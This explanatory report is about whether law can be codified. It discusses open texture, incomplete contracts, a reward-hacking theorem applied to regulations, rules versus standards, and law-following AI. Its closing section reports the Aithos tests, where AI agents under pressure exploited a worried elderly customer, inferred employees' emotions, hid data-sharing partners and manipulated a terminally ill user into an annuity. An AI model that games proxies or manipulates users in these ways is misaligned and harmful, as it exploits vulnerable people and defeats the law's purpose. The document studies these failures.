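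The tax software works partly because officials choose not to routinely challenge people who rely on the published rules, although they could. A judge who disallows a tax shelter uses the kind of discretion that officials give up for ordinary returns. Removing all such discretion would give shelter promoters the same certainty as honest taxpayers. Smart contracts do remove it, because no official applies them. Tax authorities can instead keep the treatment of ordinary wages predictable and reserve their discretion for transactions like the straddle, as long as they can tell the two apart.

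### What codifying a body of law would require

The failures in the eight cases suggest seven requirements:

1. Authoritative facts. The program needs a record that the law accepts as true. A blockchain provides one for ownership but not for the value of an asset. Robodebt had yearly incomes where the law required fortnightly ones, and a driverless car has to build its own record from sensors.
2. Settled meanings. French family benefits come close, because they depend mostly on ages, incomes and addresses. The American relief for home sellers has a settled meaning for "2 years" but not for "principal residence", and Britain's "careful and competent" driver has none.
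3. Ranked exceptions. Catala meets this requirement by stopping when two exceptions conflict and nobody has ranked them. Boston's priorities also have a fixed order. Waymo's software had a ranking too, but it put clearing the way above waiting for a school bus.
4. A stated purpose, exact enough to check. Boston could state one, that no family gains by lying. The regret audit offers one for pricing if the regulator knows the seller's costs. Tax reliefs seldom have one, and SocioHack's rule systems had only scores.
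5. Tests against real outcomes. Bae's comparison with Korean company reports is the clearest example, and Huang and colleagues tested smart contract patches on past customers' transactions. Nobody checked SocioHack's simulated consequences in this way. A sample of payslips would have exposed Robodebt.
6. Version control, meaning a record of which text applied on which date. Blockchains keep one automatically. Bae's programs needed one because many companies' status depended on a clause that had since expired.
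7. Someone with the power to correct results. Tax law has courts, but most smart contracts have nobody. Robodebt had tribunals, but their rulings corrected individual debts and left the program running, so this power has to extend to the code itself.

Boston's procedure comes closest to meeting all seven, largely because it answers one small question using few facts. Whole legal systems fail most of them, although some parts, such as the duty to cite a power, may meet several.

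### The argument from open texture

Hart's argument about vehicles in the park can be made into a general case against complete codification:

1. The people who write a rule cannot foresee every case it will meet.
2. They have not decided what they want in the cases they do not foresee.
3. A completely codified rule gives an answer in every case.
4. It will therefore decide some cases that nobody has thought about, sometimes in ways its writers would have rejected.

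The first premise is false for Boston, where the only inputs are rankings, priorities and places, and the proof covers every combination. It is true of The DAO, even though its code could receive only certain kinds of message, because the designers had not imagined one function calling itself during a payment. A proof can cover cases that nobody has imagined, so formal verification can deal with surprises of this kind, but not with a new kind of vehicle on a real road.

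The conclusion leaves open how often the bad answers will matter. In Bae's study, the clause with two possible meanings changed fewer than 2% of the answers. A benefits office could accept that if somebody corrected the mistakes. The argument is much stronger where people can choose to put themselves in the unforeseen case. Multinationals did this when they moved their patents to Irish companies run from Bermuda, whereas abandoned babies do not choose their circumstances to exploit the British Nationality Act.

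### The argument from incomplete contracts

Economists reached a similar conclusion about contracts without relying on the vagueness of words. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Moore and Hart (the economist Oliver Hart, not the philosopher) assume that it is often impractical to specify every relevant contingency. A contract can include a procedure for revising its terms to fill the gaps, but they find that such procedures are severely limited because the parties can always abandon the contract and negotiate a new one.

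Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the theory to the reward functions that developers write for AI. Their example is a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, and the seller doesn't mean to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. The argument has three premises:

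1. People cannot think of every contingency, or find that writing them all down costs more than it is worth.
2. A contract cannot usefully depend on facts that an outside enforcer cannot verify.
3. Courts, customs and later bargaining fill the gaps that remain.

If all three are true, the agreement always included more than its written terms, and code that contains only those terms will sometimes fail the people who signed the agreement.

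AI weakens the first premise most. *AI and the law* (2024) predicts that AI will help lawyers write more complete contracts. AI weakens the second premise less, because a language model that drafts perfectly still can't observe a seller's true costs or a taxpayer's motives. Mango Markets illustrates the third, since it had no written terms from which a court could derive a duty to repay. Its token holders had to bargain with Eisenberg after the code had paid him, and they recovered only part of the money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the first contract sets the terms on which people bargain over the next.

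They also draw on research showing that a partial specification can do harm even if everything in it is correct. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores gets more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests don't measure, so a flat salary may work better. It is easy to reward a driverless car for speed but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers, so its designers may have to reward speed less than they could.

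The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole criticized the theory in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, questioning whether the difficulty of describing future events forces contracts to be incomplete. People who can't describe an event in advance may still know what it could be worth to them. They could then sign a contract that requires them to report what happened and makes honesty their best strategy, much as a strategy-proof procedure does. Moore and Hart replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give the theory a rigorous basis. The dispute depends largely on whether the parties can commit never to renegotiate. An unchangeable smart contract comes closer to such a commitment than any paper contract, but most of the network's participants renegotiated after The DAO lost its money.

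### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

The third argument is a theorem. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which measures what people want, with a proxy, the measure that an AI actually optimises. A policy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation. Let J₁ be a policy's average total under the true reward and J₂ its total under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

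J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, moving from π′ to π improves the score but makes the real result worse. To apply this to law, let the purpose be the true reward and the text the proxy. Suppose a regulation gives a factory a daily score for running a filter that protects a river:

| Policy | Benefit to the river | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full power every day | 10 | 10 |
| Half power every day | 6 | 2 |
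| Filter off every day | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin each day: full power or off | 5 on average | 5 on average |

The regulation ranks the first three policies correctly, but it scores the coin toss higher than steady half power, even though the coin toss does less for the river. The same would happen with any daily chance of full power between 20% and 60%. To prevent this, the regulator would have to score half power at exactly 6.

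Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general, under these conditions:

1. There are finitely many situations and actions, and the agent can reach every situation.
2. Rewards depend on the current situation and action, and add up over time, with later rewards possibly counting for less.
3. The agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures of actions.
4. The proxy does not give every policy the same total, and neither does the true reward.

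The proxy and the true reward are then a hackable pair unless they rank all policies identically. Ignoring low-scoring or highly random policies doesn't help.

The result changes if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies. There is then always a safe proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor gives them all the same total. If the factory could use only the first three policies, for example, the regulation could give half power no credit without rewarding a change for the worse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this second theorem, which fails if the policies differ in only one respect, meaning that the counts of how often each policy takes each action all lie on one line. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting can be avoided in a similar way, because it too depends on an unrestricted range of choices.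 Licensing also restricts choices, but it must stop people from alternating between permitted actions as the factory did.

Many legal rules depend on the past, such as whether someone has lived in a house for two years. These rules can still fit the theorem's conditions, because a programmer can include that history in the description of the current situation. The theorem also needs a true reward that ranks every policy, and this condition is harder to meet in law. If Hart was right that the park's rule-makers never decided about toy cars, no such ranking exists for the text to match in those cases.

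The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to actual hacking, since the two policies might be hard to find or differ very little. A legislature mostly needs the highest-scoring conduct to be acceptable, which is much easier to achieve. In the factory example, full power is best for both the score and the river. Likewise, deferred acceptance has to make an honest list a best choice, but its ranking of two dishonest lists doesn't matter.

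*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues, that is closer to this standard. It applies only to proxies that track the true reward reasonably well under some ordinary reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it gives a worse true result than the reference policy. The paper proves that proxies corrected by its method are not hackable in this sense. If the reference policy is how ordinary taxpayers behave, tax law without anti-avoidance rules would be hackable, because the people who follow the text most cleverly contribute less than the legislature intended.

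*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the argument to agents that have the right goal but a wrong picture of how the world works. With a wide enough choice of policies, almost any mistake in that picture will make some worse policy look better, and limiting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee safety in this case. Even under a perfectly written traffic code, a self-driving car that misjudges how other vehicles will move could still choose a worse way to drive. The paper derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before such errors exceed a chosen size.

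### Rules, standards and the price of judgement

None of these arguments prevents a legislature from codifying part of the law, so it still has to decide which part. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats this as a question of cost. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for the court that judges them later. Suppose a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard and saves *c* each time somebody applies it. If people apply it *n* times, the rule is cheaper when

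*n* × *c* > *F*.

If the extra drafting cost *F* is $1 million and the saving per application *c* is $200, the rule pays for itself after 5,000 applications. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $100,000 but makes judgement so cheap that the rule saves only $2 per application, the rule needs 50,000 applications. If it still saved $50 each time, it would need only 2,000. Whether cheaper AI favours rules or standards therefore depends on whether drafting or judging gets cheaper faster.

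If a rule loses *L* more to exploits than a standard would, it is cheaper than the standard only if *n* × *c* > *F* + *L*. An extra loss of $1 million raises the break-even point in the example from 50,000 applications to 550,000. Easier searching for loopholes increases *L* for rules with valuable loopholes, such as those in tax, but hardly affects a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Standards keep their advantage of losing less to exploits only if people can't test their schemes on a copy of the judge beforehand.

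Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow rules than standards, because they can easily find out what a rule requires before they act. An AI adviser that could reliably predict how a court would apply "reasonable" would give standards much of the same benefit.

Contracts may show which effect is stronger. Hoffman's *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* considers two opposite predictions. Companies might use AI to search their contracts for weaknesses and then write more complete ones, or they might write vaguer ones, since "Explicit rules are what AI attacks best". But in *Cheap Compute, Multiplying Contract Disputes*, Hoffman expects companies' and consumers' bots to waste resources arguing over vague words such as "timely".

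Someone must still settle the disputes that bots cannot. In *Hyperlaw*, Thompson (2026) warns that cheaper legal work may increase the burden on courts and make precedent change faster in some areas. Abramowicz (2026) suggests that if judging instead became more expensive, legal systems would have to consider using more arbitration and applying bright-line rules more firmly.

### Agents that respect the law

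Developers could also change the agents so that they refuse to break the law when their instructions would require it. Legal scholars call this law-following AI. A more ambitious version would also refuse legal actions that defeat a law's purpose.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a vase to explain what such an agent would need. Somebody who takes a job moving boxes across a room will walk round a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows that the contract has implied terms and that breaking things has consequences. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. An instruction to disturb as little as possible isn't enough, because the boxes might contain medical equipment that patients need urgently. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose agents that can consult a community's laws and norms, as the worker does, instead of relying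 on a fixed list of values.

An agent that obeyed only the wording of the law would avoid breaches but could still look for exploits. An agent that also respected the law's purpose would be harder to build. Choi (2022) argues in *Beyond Purposivism in Tax Law* that even courts need more than purpose to deal with tax shelters. Judges who follow the usual approach look for the specific purpose of a statute and fall back on general principles of tax law if they can't find one. An agent would have the same difficulty, and if it refused every plan that saved tax, it would deny its clients reliefs that the legislature meant them to have.

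Clients also have little reason to choose a scrupulous agent. When Keppo and colleagues told pricing agents to avoid collusion, the instruction worked but removed most of the sellers' profit. A company could use another model instead. A more modest design might let an agent pursue a doubtful scheme only if the client agreed to disclose it to the authorities, which would leave a court to judge its purpose.

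### The Aithos tests

In tests published in May 2026, agents often disobeyed even the wording of the law. Aithos, a Dutch non-profit, placed 12 language models in simulated jobs with tools such as email, calendars and customer records. Each of the ten scenarios gave the agent a task that, in Aithos's view, it couldn't complete without breaking a provision of the EU's AI Act or its data protection law, the GDPR. Another model played the user and adapted its pressure to the agent's responses. Three more models judged the results, and human experts, including lawyers, reviewed them.

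In more than 3,000 runs, the models' average compliance rates ranged from 7% to 54%. Raconteur reports 54% for Claude Opus 4.7, 38% for GPT-5.5, 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7% for Kimi K2.6. About a week later, Claude Opus 4.8 led the public ranking with 63%, according to MolTrust (2026).

In one scenario, an agent was told to sell upgrades to everybody, including an elderly customer who was worried by routine messages about her device. Every model used her worry to push a sale. In another, a manager asked for an overview of employees' engagement based on their workplace messages, and every model inferred the employees' emotional states. Agents sometimes resisted. Claude Opus 4.7 always questioned an instruction to hide a financial company's data-sharing partners from a customer and usually refused, but it complied in 8% of runs.

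Some of these breaches are open to legal argument. The AI Act bans exploiting a person's vulnerability only where this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, a threshold that one of the upgrades, at an extra €13, may not meet. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the ban on inferring emotions at work as covering inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, but not from written messages alone. These are the two scenarios that every model failed every time. If the ten scenarios count equally, leaving out these two raises Claude Opus 4.7's score to about 68% and Kimi K2.6's to only about 9%. *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* also gives an example that is harder to excuse, in which GPT-5.4 manipulated a terminally ill user into believing that a 30-year annuity was the best place for their savings, although it would leave nothing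 for their heirs.

Desmarais (2026), in *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds*, describes the agents as actively resisting regulation. The tests don't establish that, because nobody had told the agents to obey the law and the simulated user was designed to overcome their objections. Aithos says its figures compare models under pressure and don't predict how often agents break the law in ordinary use. It plans to test whether explicit instructions to follow the law change the agents' behavior.

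Writing the rules more clearly would do little to stop an agent that recognises a problem and carries on, as many of these did. Kevin Schawinski, whose company sells AI governance software, told Raconteur that businesses should put a checkpoint between the agent and any email, payment or change to a record. Codified rules are useful here because a program at the checkpoint can apply them automatically. One of Aithos's scenarios had an assistant pose as a human to book a dentist's appointment, and a program could block any booking message that doesn't disclose that an AI wrote it. It would be much harder for a program to determine whether a sales message takes advantage of a frightened customer.
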